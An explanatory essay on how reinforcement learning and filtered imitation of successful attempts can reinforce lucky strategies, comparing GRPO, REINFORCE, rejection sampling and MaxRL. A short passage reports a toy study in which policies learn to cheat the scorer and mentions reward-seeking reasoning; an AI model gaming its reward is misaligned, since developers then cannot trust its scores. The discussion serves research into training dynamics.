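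*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) identifies a failure unrelated to luck. It analyses methods that train one policy for many goals and can use an attempt that missed its own goal as an example of reaching another. Imitating these examples amounts to averaging the policies for all the goals and then reweighting the actions by how well they serve each one. The averaging can make a policy worse, even though the reweighting improves it. In a problem with one decision and two goals, the resulting policies scored about 13% worse than the ones they replaced.

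If there is only one goal and all the data come from attempts at it, there is no averaging step. For this case, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that imitation improves the policy, in agreement with Russo. Filtered imitation in language models is usually closer to this case, because the training set pairs each passing answer with the prompt that produced it.

### When the success criterion favours volatility

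Imitation can nevertheless make a policy much worse. In another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, one action always gives a reward of 0.99, and a second gives 1 with a probability of 1% and 0 otherwise. A policy that picks each half the time gets an average reward of 0.5. Only the second action can give a reward of 1, so a model that imitates the attempts that got 1 will choose that action every time, and its average reward will fall to 0.01.

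Russo replies that the harm comes from the criterion for success. Earning a reward of exactly 1 is a different objective from earning a high average reward, and imitation improved the policy on the first. For rewards between 0 and 1, Russo describes avoiding the problem by counting each attempt as a success with a probability equal to its reward. The sure action would then supply 99% of the successes, and imitation would raise the average reward from 0.5 to 0.98.

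A high threshold can make the two objectives favour different options in the same way. Russo illustrates this with 100 options, which the old policy picks equally often. One gives a reward of about 0.9 fairly reliably. The other 99 are volatile, averaging 0.5 with rewards clustered near 0 and 1. If success means a reward above 0.8, the reliable option succeeds 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%. At a threshold of 0.99, the reliable option succeeds only 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile one about 6%, so imitation moves the policy towards the volatile options.

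The threshold of 0.8 actually works better than Russo's faithful criterion. Under the faithful criterion, the reliable option's share rises from 1% to about 1.8%, and under the threshold to about 3%, because the threshold separates the options more sharply. Russo gives an exact formula for the trade-off. The gain from a substitute criterion, relative to the gain from the faithful one, is

√(action-influence under the substitute / action-influence under the true reward) × correlation

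where the correlation is between how much better or worse than average each action is by the two criteria. Raising the threshold can increase the first factor, but eventually the correlation turns negative and the policy gets worse.

The reply holds well for training on a pass-or-fail score, provided that a pass is what the developer wants and the checker is right. The developer then has no threshold to set too high, and a volatile strategy gets no extra credit for an occasional spectacular result, so a gamble that passes 20% of the time averages a score of 0.2.

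But a single round may still not find the best strategy. The customer-service agent's success criterion is the true objective, yet the agent still gambles in 96.1% of conversations afterwards. Russo accepts the earlier finding that success conditioning does not generally recover optimal policies. Whether the gamble eventually disappears depends on what happens when the new policy generates the next batch.

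### Luck that the learner cannot recreate

For plain text with a fixed answer key, the same formula gives a far better result. If each complete answer counts as one action, its success rate is either 0 or 1, so the success-conditioned policy gives zero probability to every failing answer. The action-influence is (1 − p)/p, which is just enough for one perfectly fitted round to raise the model's success rate on a prompt from p to 1.

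This includes the botched list of the divisors of 360, which the model can repeat word for word and pass again.

Real training does not fit the data perfectly, and developers mainly want the model to do well on new prompts. A model asked for the divisors of 420 cannot reuse the old list, but it can carry over the habit of listing divisors, and its errors may not cancel out this time. The arithmetic of the 20% gamble applies to such habits, even when nothing random happens after the text is complete.

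In a random environment, even an exact copy of a successful action can fail. One of the 198 successful gambles might be to cancel the third order on the list. The agent can repeat that action perfectly, but the next customer will mean a different order four times out of five. Russo distinguishes the situations that appear in successful rollouts from those that the imitating policy will meet. The two are the same in text generation, but in a random environment lucky situations are over-represented in the successful rollouts.

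Suppose a tool breaks down in 25% of an agent's runs, whatever the agent does. The agent passes 80% of the runs without a breakdown and 20% of the runs with one. It therefore passes 65% of all runs, and only 7.7% of those passes include a breakdown. An agent trained on the passes will still meet breakdowns in 25% of its runs, but will have seen few examples of how to recover from them.

With a perfect fit this would do no damage, because the formula for π₊ holds separately at each point in a rollout, including the moment after a breakdown. An imperfect fit is another matter, since the model may make its worst errors where it has the fewest examples. Russo limits the resulting change in success rate to √(MΔ/2). Here Δ is how far the training loss remains above its minimum, and M is the largest ratio between how often the success-conditioned policy meets a situation and how often the successful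 rollouts contain it. (The main text of the paper prints this ratio upside down, but the proof uses it this way round.)

For text generation M is 1. In the breakdown example it is at least 25/7.7, or about 3.25, so the same training error allows a loss of success at least 1.8 times as large.

### Agents that use tools or deal with people

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning on successful runs as a standard method for language-model agents. In *Marathoner* (2026), the model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks through each of three agent programs, with network access. No program succeeded on more than 27% of the tasks. Filtering left 40,820 successful runs, which became the training data for a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. Because the attempts came from Kimi K3, a stronger model, Russo's theorem compares the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B with Kimi K3 and gives no guarantee relative to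 Qwen3.5-9B before fine-tuning.

Luck can enter through network access, and also through the people an agent deals with. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents by having a second language model play the customer. The agent uses tools to handle airline and retail requests, and the reward is 1 if the final database matches the expected one and 0 otherwise (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 2026). The simulated customer can phrase things differently each time, so both sides of the conversation vary between runs (*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, 2025).

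Yao and colleagues measured reliability with pass^k, the probability that all of k attempts at a task succeed. The best agents of 2024 passed all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks. If an agent had always passed or always failed any given task, this figure would have equalled its success rate on a single attempt. The measure does not separate luck in how the customer behaved from luck in the agent's own sampling, but either way a single pass was weak evidence that the agent had found a reliable method.

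Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, separated the effect of tool faults on rewards from the effect of the agent's own behaviour. The study trained a 2-billion-parameter model to use 13 tools in a simulated back office, where a quarter of the eligible tool calls went wrong. For each of 16 test tasks, Sakib fixed eight patterns of faults and ran the agent eight times under each pattern. The fault pattern explained 33–38% of the variance in rewards at the start of training and 44–53% at the end. One plausible reason for the rise is that the agent's own behaviour had become more consistent.

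Because Sakib chose the faults to make luck matter, we can infer little from the numbers about how much luck a typical agent encounters. The remaining variance includes whether the agent coped with a particular fault, so it doesn't reflect skill alone.

Luck on this scale did not prevent learning. Agents trained with faults, using a version of GRPO, succeeded in 61.8% of test runs with faults. Agents trained without faults succeeded in 56.4%, a rough reference based on only two training runs. Sakib then gave all eight attempts at a task the same pattern of faults, so that GRPO compared attempts with similar luck. Final success rose to 66.8%. This result is tentative because it rests on three pairs of runs and the method missed Sakib's preregistered target for learning speed.

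In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) pursue a similar idea for reinforcement learning in general. Their method trains a model to predict how a recorded attempt would have turned out if the agent had acted differently while the environment's random events stayed the same. It subtracts the predicted return from the actual one, so an action gets credit only for what it changed. They prove that, under stated conditions, this makes the policy gradient less noisy without biasing it.

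Plain filtered imitation cannot use such comparisons. If all eight attempts share the same faults, an easy pattern of faults yields many passes and a hard one yields few or none. But each attempt still faces the same mixture of patterns as before, so the average composition of the pool of passes doesn't change, and lucky runs remain over-represented.

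## What repeated rounds average out, and what happens when successes are few

After one round of imitation, the customer-service agent still gambles on an order in 96.1% of conversations. Suppose it now handles 1,000 new customers. It gambles with about 961 of them and passes 192 times, and it asks the other 39 which order they mean and passes 31 times. Training on these 223 passes lowers the odds of gambling over asking from 24.8 to 1 to 6.2 to 1. After four rounds in all, asking is the more common strategy:

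| Rounds completed | Odds of gambling over asking | Share that ask first | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 | 1% | 20.6% |
| 1 | 24.8 to 1 | 3.9% | 22.3% |
| 2 | 6.2 to 1 | 13.9% | 28.3% |
| 3 | 1.5 to 1 | 39.3% | 43.6% |
| 4 | 0.4 to 1 | 72.1% | 63.3% |
| 6 | 0.02 to 1 | 97.6% | 78.6% |

### The odds formula

Each round multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two success rates, which is 20/80 here. For any strategies A and B, the odds after n rounds are

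odds of A over B = starting odds × (Q(A) / Q(B))ⁿ

With more than two strategies, the share of each one is proportional to π₀(a) × Q(a)ⁿ.

The term Q(a)ⁿ is also the probability that n separate attempts with strategy a all pass. So n rounds of imitation give the same mix of strategies as a single, stricter filter that draws a strategy from the old policy, uses it n times and keeps it only if every attempt passes. A poor strategy can easily pass once by luck, but it rarely passes repeatedly. Gambling passes four times in a row 0.16% of the time, compared with 41% for asking.

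The number of rounds a better strategy needs to catch up is the logarithm of the starting odds against it divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the two success rates. If the odds are 99 to 1 and the better strategy succeeds 4 times as often, it needs 3.3 rounds. If it succeeds only 1.2 times as often, it needs about 25. At the same odds, Russo's two options, which succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, would require about 230 rounds.

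Developers rarely run that many rounds. In Havrilla and colleagues' experiments, expert iteration stopped improving after two. After two rounds, the customer-service agent would still be gambling in 86% of conversations. More rounds would eventually remove most of the effect of luck, but a short training run may end long before then unless the better strategy is several times as reliable as the worse one.

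The formula assumes large batches, a perfect fit and constant success rates. It also holds for methods such as STaR and ReST-EM, which restart from the original model each round, because a perfect fit depends on the successful samples and not on the starting parameters.

### How new attempts bring back the failures

The 792 failed gambles in the first batch never entered the training set, but they lowered gambling's share of the passes, so the next policy gambles 961 times per 1,000 conversations instead of 990. When those gambles fail at the same rate, gambling's share falls again. A strategy that often fails therefore makes up less and less of each new batch.

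In the business-book analogy, each generation of new firms would copy the surviving firms and then have to survive in a new market. A risky strategy could look good in the first generation, but the share of firms using it would shrink in later ones.

Collecting new episodes after each round also reduces the effect of luck. In the gambling task of Paster and colleagues, the safe action gave a reward of exactly 1 twice as often as the bad gamble did, so a model that imitated the recorded episodes with that reward still gambled a third of the time. If it had collected new episodes after each round, its share of gambles would have fallen to a fifth after the second round, a ninth after the third, and 3% after the fifth.

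More training on an old batch has no such effect. A customer-service agent that trains on its first 206 passes a hundred times will approach odds of 24.8 to 1 of gambling rather than asking, and stay there. Adding new passes to the old ones instead of replacing them also slows the correction. After two rounds, the combined file would hold ten successful gambles for every successful question, compared with 6.2 in the newest batch alone.

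Resampling removes a lucky strategy only if the policy also samples a strategy that passes more often. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test.

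Copying a suggestion that is right half the time probably passed more often than the small model's own arithmetic did. If so, each new batch would have strengthened the habit of copying.

### Ratios and differences

Policy-gradient training also samples again after each update, but it corrects the odds at a different rate. We can compare the two methods using a *softmax* policy, in which each strategy *a* has its own parameter θ(a) and a probability proportional to e^θ(a). The log odds between two strategies are then the difference between their parameters.

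The exact policy gradient raises θ(a) at the rate π(a) × (Q(a) − p), where p is the overall success rate. If A and B are the only strategies, the log-odds of A over B change at the rate

2 × π(A) × π(B) × (Q(A) − Q(B))

The *natural policy gradient*, an idealised relative of PPO, removes the dependence on how common each strategy is, so the log-odds change at the rate Q(A) − Q(B). One round of filtered imitation changes them by log Q(A) − log Q(B), so imitation responds to the ratio of the success rates, while both gradients respond to the difference.

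In the table below, training time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, with steps small enough to follow the exact gradient. Rounds and training time are measured in different units, so the numbers can be compared only within a column.

| Success rates (common strategy, better strategy) | Starting share of the better strategy | Rounds of imitation until it leads | Training time, natural gradient | Training time, plain gradient |
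|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 80% | 1% | 4 | 7.7 | 90 |
| 2%, 8% | 1% | 4 | 77 | 902 |
| 20%, 24% | 1% | 26 | 115 | 1,352 |
| 20%, 80% | 0.1% | 5 | 11.5 | 844 |

Dividing both success rates by ten doesn't affect imitation, but it makes both gradient methods take ten times as long. When rewards are sparse, even a strategy that is four times as reliable has a success rate only a few percentage points higher, so a method that follows expected reward corrects the policy slowly. This slowdown is the factor of 1/p from Russo's Lemma 5.1, appearing over a whole training run.

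Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains an equation of the same form for GRPO. The equation expresses the gap between a behaviour and its alternatives in standard deviations of the reward, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The company estimated the starting share and the gap from a few dozen groups of rollouts before training, and fitted a single learning constant on one completed run.

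A version of the equation for the reward itself predicted how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler prediction based only on *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. The equation for behaviours also predicted whether particular bad habits would grow or shrink under different reward functions. There is less evidence for predicting individual habits, because the 318 runs tested only the reward version.

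### When a batch contains only a few passes

The calculations so far assume that each strategy's share of the passes matches its probability. With few passes, it often will not.

Suppose a policy's common strategy passes 0.2% of the time, and a better strategy, used in 1% of attempts, passes 2% of the time. The better strategy's pass rate is 10 times as high, so with unlimited samples the policy would use both about equally often after two rounds. But a batch of 1,000 rollouts contains on average about two passes from the common strategy and 0.2 from the better one. The chance that it contains none from the better one is (1 − 0.01 × 0.02)^1000, or about 82%.

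There are three possible outcomes:

- In 71% of batches, every pass comes from the common strategy.
- In 11%, nothing passes and the policy stays as it was.
- In 18%, the better strategy passes at least once.

If the successes all come from the common strategy and the model fits them perfectly, the better strategy's share drops to zero. Later batches will then never contain it, so further rounds can't correct the mistake.

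Yet the procedure is not biased against the better strategy. Among batches with at least one pass, the better strategy's share of the passes averages 9.2%, the same as in an unlimited batch. Its share is zero in about four out of five of those batches and far above 9.2% in the rest. The lack of bias is a property of the average over many possible training runs, but a developer usually has only one. In that run, each update changes what the next batch can contain, so early errors may not cancel out later.

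Biologists call the same effect genetic drift. In a small population, a useful variant can disappear because its few carriers happen to leave no offspring.

A larger batch helps, but it takes about 15,000 rollouts to have a 95% chance of at least one pass from the better strategy. Smaller updates also help. With the plain policy gradient, a pass moves the log-odds in proportion to the share of attempts that use the other strategy. A pass from the common strategy therefore has a weight of 0.01, and one from the better strategy has a weight of 0.99 in the opposite direction. Two lucky passes from the common strategy move the policy only slightly, and a single pass from the better strategy outweighs dozens of them. At small step sizes, the policy changes little over the five or six batches that it takes on average for the better strategy to pass.

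A language model uses the same parameters across strategies and prompts, so a strategy that never passes on one prompt may still become more likely there if it passes on similar ones. A strategy is therefore less certain to disappear completely than in the two-strategy calculation, especially if it is a general habit such as asking for clarification when a request is unclear.

### How quickly an update commits

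In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) studied when a training method can get stuck on a suboptimal action. They supposed that the policy draws the same action at every step, and asked how quickly training pushes that action's probability toward 1. The *committal rate* is the largest power α for which the probability of drawing any other action shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α, where t is the number of steps.

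They prove that if this rate is above 1 for any worse action, the method is not guaranteed to reach the best one. The probability of drawing the same action at every step is the product of its probabilities at each step. If the chance of drawing something else is 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, this product stays above 28%, so the policy may never try another action again. If the chance is instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the product goes to zero, and the policy will eventually try another action.

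The natural policy gradient has an infinite committal rate because each draw of an action raises that action's parameter by at least a fixed amount. A variant that rescales every gradient to the same length also has an infinite rate. Mei and colleagues prove that both methods have a positive probability of settling on any action, including the worst. The plain softmax gradient has a rate of exactly 1, and its shortfall from the best policy converges to zero in probability.

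These results cover a single decision with a limited number of actions and a separate parameter for each action. At each step, the method samples one or a fixed number of actions from the current policy. All rewards are positive and free of noise, and the methods that fail use no baseline. Pass-or-fail training of a language model breaks several of these assumptions, since most attempts earn 0 and the same strategy may pass or fail. The mechanism still matters because filtered imitation also makes whatever passed more likely and never directly penalises a strategy for failing. Fitting a finite batch perfectly commits the policy even faster than the natural gradient does, since one batch can eliminate an alternative.

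Mei and colleagues show that a broad class of methods has a trade-off between speed and certainty. If such a method treats at least one worse action the same way as the best one, it can't both be certain of finding the best action and have a chance of converging faster than 1/t. They suggest running a fast method several times and keeping the best run. The number of runs needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. They also offer this trade-off as an explanation for why reinforcement learning results vary so much between random seeds.

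*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that subtracting the policy's current expected reward as a baseline lets the natural gradient reach the best action with probability 1, even when rewards are noisy. The baseline works by making updates less aggressive. As one action comes to dominate, the baseline approaches that action's average reward, so drawing it again changes the policy little. Noise reduction can't explain the result, because the variance is unbounded with or without a baseline.

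In the batch of 1,000, the common strategy might pass twice in 990 attempts while the better one never passes. Without a baseline, the common strategy's rewards add up to 2. Subtracting the batch average of 0.002 from each of its 990 rewards reduces the total to 0.02. Nearly all of this reduction comes from the failures, each of which gets a tiny negative weight. Filtered imitation discards the failures, so it loses nearly all of the reduction.

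The proof for noisy rewards can't be used directly as a training method, because its baseline is the true expected reward and its step size depends on the true average reward of each action. GRPO has only an estimate of that baseline from one group of responses.

Later work strengthened the case for the plain gradient. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proved that it reaches the best policy at a rate of 1/t with a constant step size. No action's probability falls faster than 1/t, so the policy keeps trying every action. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the guarantee of eventually reaching the best policy to any constant learning rate, with noisy rewards. Both results assume that training continues indefinitely. Plain softmax training can stay on a plateau for a very long time, so a run of a few hundred updates may end with the common strategy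 still the most likely.

### Correct answers that a group misses

GRPO can overlook rare successes even on prompts that the model often solves. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated the probability that a group of N rollouts changes the policy while missing a particular set of rare correct answers. If p is the success rate and τ is the probability that a rollout gives one of the rare correct answers, it is

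(1 − τ)^N − (p − τ)^N − (1 − p)^N

The first term is the chance that the group contains none of the rare answers. The other two remove the groups in which all attempts pass or all fail, since GRPO learns nothing from them. Two sets of values show how the result depends on group size:

| Group size | p = 50%, τ = 1% | p = 1%, τ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 2% |
| 8 | 92% | 7% |
| 64 | 53% | 41% |
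| 256 | 8% | 70% |
| 1,024 | under 0.1% | 36% |

The risk of updating the policy on a group that misses the rare answers is greatest at intermediate group sizes. In very small groups, all answers often get the same reward, so the policy doesn't change, while very large groups usually include the rare answers. When rewards are sparse, the risk peaks at larger group sizes, so increasing the size from 8 to 64 makes these updates more common, and a further increase makes them rarer.

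A correct answer can lose probability just because it was not in the sampled group. When the sampled answers that passed gain probability, other answers must lose it. Plyusov and colleagues simulated a policy with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of the correct answers rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small fraction of them.

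*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by analysing how solutions compete during training. A correct but specialised method can become less likely while training reinforces an easier one, such as brute computation.

F-GRPO reduces the effect by multiplying every advantage in a group by (1 − the group's success rate)^γ, where γ is a number the developer chooses, so groups with many passes count for less. With Qwen2.5-7B and groups of eight, this raised average pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3%. It also raised the scores of two related methods, DAPO (from 69.3% to 72.5%) and CISPO (from 73.2% to 76.8%). On AIME 2025, F-GRPO with groups of eight reached about the same pass@256 as ordinary GRPO with groups of 32.

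F-GRPO's correction mainly affects easier prompts. With γ = 1, it reduces the weight of a group with seven passes in eight attempts to one eighth, but a group with one pass in eight keeps seven eighths of its weight. If that one pass came from an inferior strategy, F-GRPO reinforces it almost as strongly as GRPO would.

### Habits inherited from pretraining

Pretraining and fine-tuning make some strategies common and others rare before reinforcement learning begins. In the earlier comparison of training times, reducing the better strategy's starting share from 1% to 0.1% added one round of imitation and made the plain gradient take about nine times as long, because its updates shrink along with the share. These figures don't account for sampling luck. A strategy with a share of 0.1% and a success rate of 2% succeeds on average once in every 50,000 rollouts, or once in 50 batches of 1,000.

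A strategy that never appears cannot become more common. Soubki and colleagues derive this from the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Applied to training, the equation gives the change in a trait's average level as the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the update multiplies each output's probability.

In the customer-service example, the first round multiplies the probability of gambling by 0.97 and the probability of asking by 3.88. The covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 × (3.88 − 0.97), or about 0.029, which equals the rise in asking from 1% to 3.9%. If no output had the trait, the covariance would be zero, no matter how useful the trait might be.

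Reflection AI faced this problem when it trained its model to admit that it did not know an answer. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. The starting model hardly ever abstained, so the team first fine-tuned it on examples, about two-thirds of which were abstentions. For reinforcement learning, the team then chose questions on which the model's responses earned different rewards. During training, the model made fewer confident errors, and its accuracy on questions whose answers it had known beforehand stayed roughly the same.

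Models with the same starting score can learn at different speeds. When training for open-ended conversation, Reflection AI rewrote the reasoning in its fine-tuning examples to be shorter and less formulaic. The starting score did not change, but the same reinforcement learning procedure then raised it much faster.

Pretraining can also determine which of several equally good strategies wins. In a 2026 toy model by Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's starting point shapes later training, two actions earn the same high reward and a third earns less. The exact plain gradient multiplies an action's advantage by its current probability, so the good action that starts out more common gains faster and keeps increasing its lead. In filtered imitation, by contrast, the odds formula gives a ratio of 1 for equal success rates, so large batches would preserve the inherited preference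 without strengthening it.

When Geodesic started the two good actions at equal probabilities and trained with small batches and large steps, individual runs moved towards one action or the other depending on what they happened to sample early.

Geodesic also tested a toy model in which an honest method earned an average reward of 0.8 and cheating the scorer earned 1. When cheating started out rare, the policy learned the honest method first and moved to cheating only after much more training. With small batches, some runs sampled cheating early and learned it, even from starting points where a policy trained on the exact gradient stayed honest for the same number of steps. Geodesic stresses that a toy model cannot show that large language models behave this way.

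A strategy that starts out very rare may still come to dominate if the training tasks are varied enough. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, this can happen with reward-seeking reasoning, which aims at whatever will score well. One plausible reason is that a strategy useful on many tasks gains from successes on all of them, while a specialised habit gains only from successes on its own tasks.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models. Such measurements could help developers tell whether a habit persists because attempts that use it succeed more often or mostly because the model started with it.

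## How the weight given to rare successes changes the objective

Training sets usually mix easy and hard prompts, and a behavior that helps on some prompts can hurt on others. Which behavior training favors depends on how much weight an extra success gets on a hard prompt compared with an easy one. Methods that learn from successes differ in this weight, sometimes only because they divide by a different number.

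### Three objectives from the same successes

Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several methods with binary rewards each raise the average over prompts of an increasing function of the success rate p. The function is p itself for REINFORCE, close to log p for rejection sampling, and close to 2 arcsin √p for GRPO.

The logarithm follows from the identity derived earlier. REINFORCE sums the gradients of a prompt's passes and divides by the number of attempts, which gives ∇p on average. Davis and Recht's version of rejection sampling divides the same sum by the number of passes, which gives ∇p/p. By the chain rule, this is the gradient of log p, so averaging over prompts gives the gradient of the average log p.

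The factor 1/p comes from Russo's Lemma 5.1, applied here to each prompt separately. GRPO instead divides by the standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), and 1/√(p(1 − p)) is the derivative of 2 arcsin √p.

The derivation ignores groups without a pass. With N rollouts, these groups shorten the average update by a factor of 1 − (1 − p)^N. GRPO has a similar shortfall, for which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive an exact formula. The table gives the weight that each method puts on a small rise in a prompt's success rate, with unlimited rollouts and with groups of eight:

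| Success rate | REINFORCE | Rejection sampling, unlimited | GRPO, unlimited | Rejection sampling, groups of 8 | GRPO, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 10 | 7.7 | 2.6 |

In small groups, much of the extra weight on hard prompts disappears. Davis and Recht show that a developer can optimize the full logarithmic objective by sampling each prompt until it has passed a fixed number of times, but a prompt with a 1% success rate then needs an average of 100 attempts per pass. *SERA* proposes a correction that takes less compute, which gives harder prompts a larger share of a fixed number of rollouts.

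GRPO also gives extra weight to very easy prompts. At a success rate of 99% its weight is 10, the same as at 1%, while the logarithm's weight is 1.01. Bay and Yearick calculated the effect for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates. GRPO's division by the standard deviation raised the share of the gradient that comes from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

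### Ten prompts and two habits

On a single prompt, the three objectives have the same optimum, because each one rises whenever p does. They also share an optimum across multiple prompts if the model can choose the best behaviour for each prompt separately. Their optima can differ when the model has to use the same behaviour for every prompt.

Suppose a model can answer ten prompts either by careful working or by guessing from first impressions. Careful working passes 90% of the time on nine prompts, but almost always falls into a trap on the tenth:

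| | Careful habit | Guessing habit |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on each of nine prompts | 90% | 80% |
| Success rate on the tenth prompt | 1% | 20% |
| Average success rate | 0.811 | 0.740 |
| Sum of log p | −5.55 | −3.62 |
| Sum of 2 arcsin √p | 22.7 | 20.9 |

Higher is better in every row. The careful habit scores higher under the average and the arcsine, and guessing scores higher under the logarithm. Changes in the logarithm depend on ratios, so a rise from 1% to 20% on one prompt adds 3.0, while a fall from 90% to 80% subtracts only 0.12 on each of the other nine.

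The choice of weight can therefore move training in opposite directions on the same rollouts. Suppose the model starts by guessing half the time on every prompt. If every pass counts equally, one round of imitation lowers the share of guesses to 47.7%, because guessing produces fewer passes overall. If every prompt counts equally, the share rises to 51.9%, because 95% of the passes on the tenth prompt come from guesses. Over many rounds, weighting passes equally eliminates guessing and gives an average success rate of 81.1%, while weighting prompts equally leads to 85% guessing and a success rate of 75.0%. A model that could recognise the tenth prompt and guess only there would reach 83% and score better under all three objectives.

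The logarithm favors guessing because it gives hard prompts a large weight, even though guessing loses 90 passes and gains only 19 per 100 attempts at each prompt. This is not survivorship bias in the strict sense, because the success rates in the table already count every failure, and on any one prompt the habit that passes more often still gains.

The result can look much the same to a developer who wants reliable answers, since the model ends up with a habit that fails more often. Giving prompts equal weight also hides how hard each one was, because a prompt that passed once in 100 attempts counts as much in the training data as one that passed 90 times. If the tenth prompt is a multiple-choice question with five options, blind guessing would pass 20% of the time, so training on those lucky passes would strengthen guessing everywhere.

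Real prompts do conflict in this way. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, 2026) studied training on pass@k, which gives a prompt with success rate p the weight k(1 − p)^(k−1). For pass@8, this weight is about 7.5 at a success rate of 1% and less than a millionth at 90%. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on this objective for 500 steps, in five runs. On held-out problems, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while single-attempt accuracy fell from 70.1% to 67.7%.

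On any one prompt, the gradients for pass@8 and for single-attempt accuracy point in the same direction. The two objectives conflicted in the models that Barakat and colleagues examined because prompts share parameters, and updates that helped hard prompts tended to reduce average accuracy. The logarithmic objective should cause a milder conflict than pass@8 because it still gives a weight of 1.1 to a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time.

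### MaxRL

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* adopts the logarithm on purpose, in a method called MaxRL. Its advantage is GRPO's with a different denominator:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_N)) / mean(r₁, …, r_N)

If one of eight rollouts passes, the pass gets a weight of +7 and each failure −1, compared with +2.65 and −0.38 under GRPO.

The argument for the logarithm comes from supervised learning, where a classifier normally learns by maximising the log-probability of the correct label, a method called *maximum likelihood*. A language model that reasons before answering also gives the correct answer some probability, p, so on this view log p is the natural objective. But computing p exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of every line of reasoning that leads to that answer. As a workaround, developers use reinforcement learning to maximise expected reward, which raises p instead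 of log p.

A standard series connects the two:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Since (1 − p)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail, it equals 1 − pass@k. Taking the gradient of each term gives

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The later terms contribute most when p is small, because that is when extra attempts most increase the chance of a pass.

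A finite group of rollouts cannot estimate the whole series. Averaging ∇log π(y) over the passes among N rollouts estimates exactly the first N terms. In practice, MaxRL estimates only the first N − 1, because it subtracts a baseline but skips groups without a pass. The first T terms give a prompt with success rate p the weight (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p. At a success rate of 1%, MaxRL's weight is 14 with 16 rollouts and 72 with 128.

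In REINFORCE, extra rollouts only make the gradient estimate less noisy, but in MaxRL they change the objective. On the ten prompts above, MaxRL favours the careful habit with up to eight rollouts and guessing with nine or more.

### What MaxRL achieved

The first experiment used image classification, where the exact likelihood is available for comparison. An untrained network picks the right category about 0.1% of the time. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress even with many samples per image, while MaxRL came close to ordinary supervised training with at least 1,024 samples.

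Two further experiments trained a 3-million-parameter model to solve mazes and a 360-million-parameter language model to solve grade-school maths problems, both with 128 rollouts per prompt. PKPO, one of the methods in the comparison, optimises pass@16 directly in these runs:

| Task and measure | GRPO | PKPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, single attempt | 39.6% | 74.5% | 84.4% |
| Mazes, pass@256 | 43.0% | 77.9% | 94.3% |
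| Maths, single attempt | 29.3% | 30.7% | 33.2% |
| Maths, pass@1024 | 48.8% | 75.9% | 83.4% |

MaxRL even beat PKPO on pass@16, by 92.2% to 76.7% on mazes and by 60.3% to 53.6% on maths. It also beat REINFORCE with a baseline, which targets single-attempt accuracy and reached 27.5% on the maths problems.

In the ten-prompt example, extra weight on the hard prompt lowers the average success rate, but in these runs extra weight on hard prompts accompanied a higher average. The example compares habits with fixed success rates, whereas these models were still learning to solve hard prompts. During the maths training, GRPO drove the success rates on many prompts to 0 or 1, where a prompt no longer provides a gradient. MaxRL kept more prompts between those extremes, so it had more prompts to learn from. It improved more slowly at first and overtook the other methods only after about 30 passes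 through the training set.

The largest experiment trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt. MaxRL had higher pass@k than both GRPO and the starting model in seven of eight comparisons. It matched GRPO's pass@k with 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples, assuming a perfect checker picks out the correct ones. With 4,096 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, the larger MaxRL model solved 27 at least once, while the starting model and the GRPO model each solved 23.

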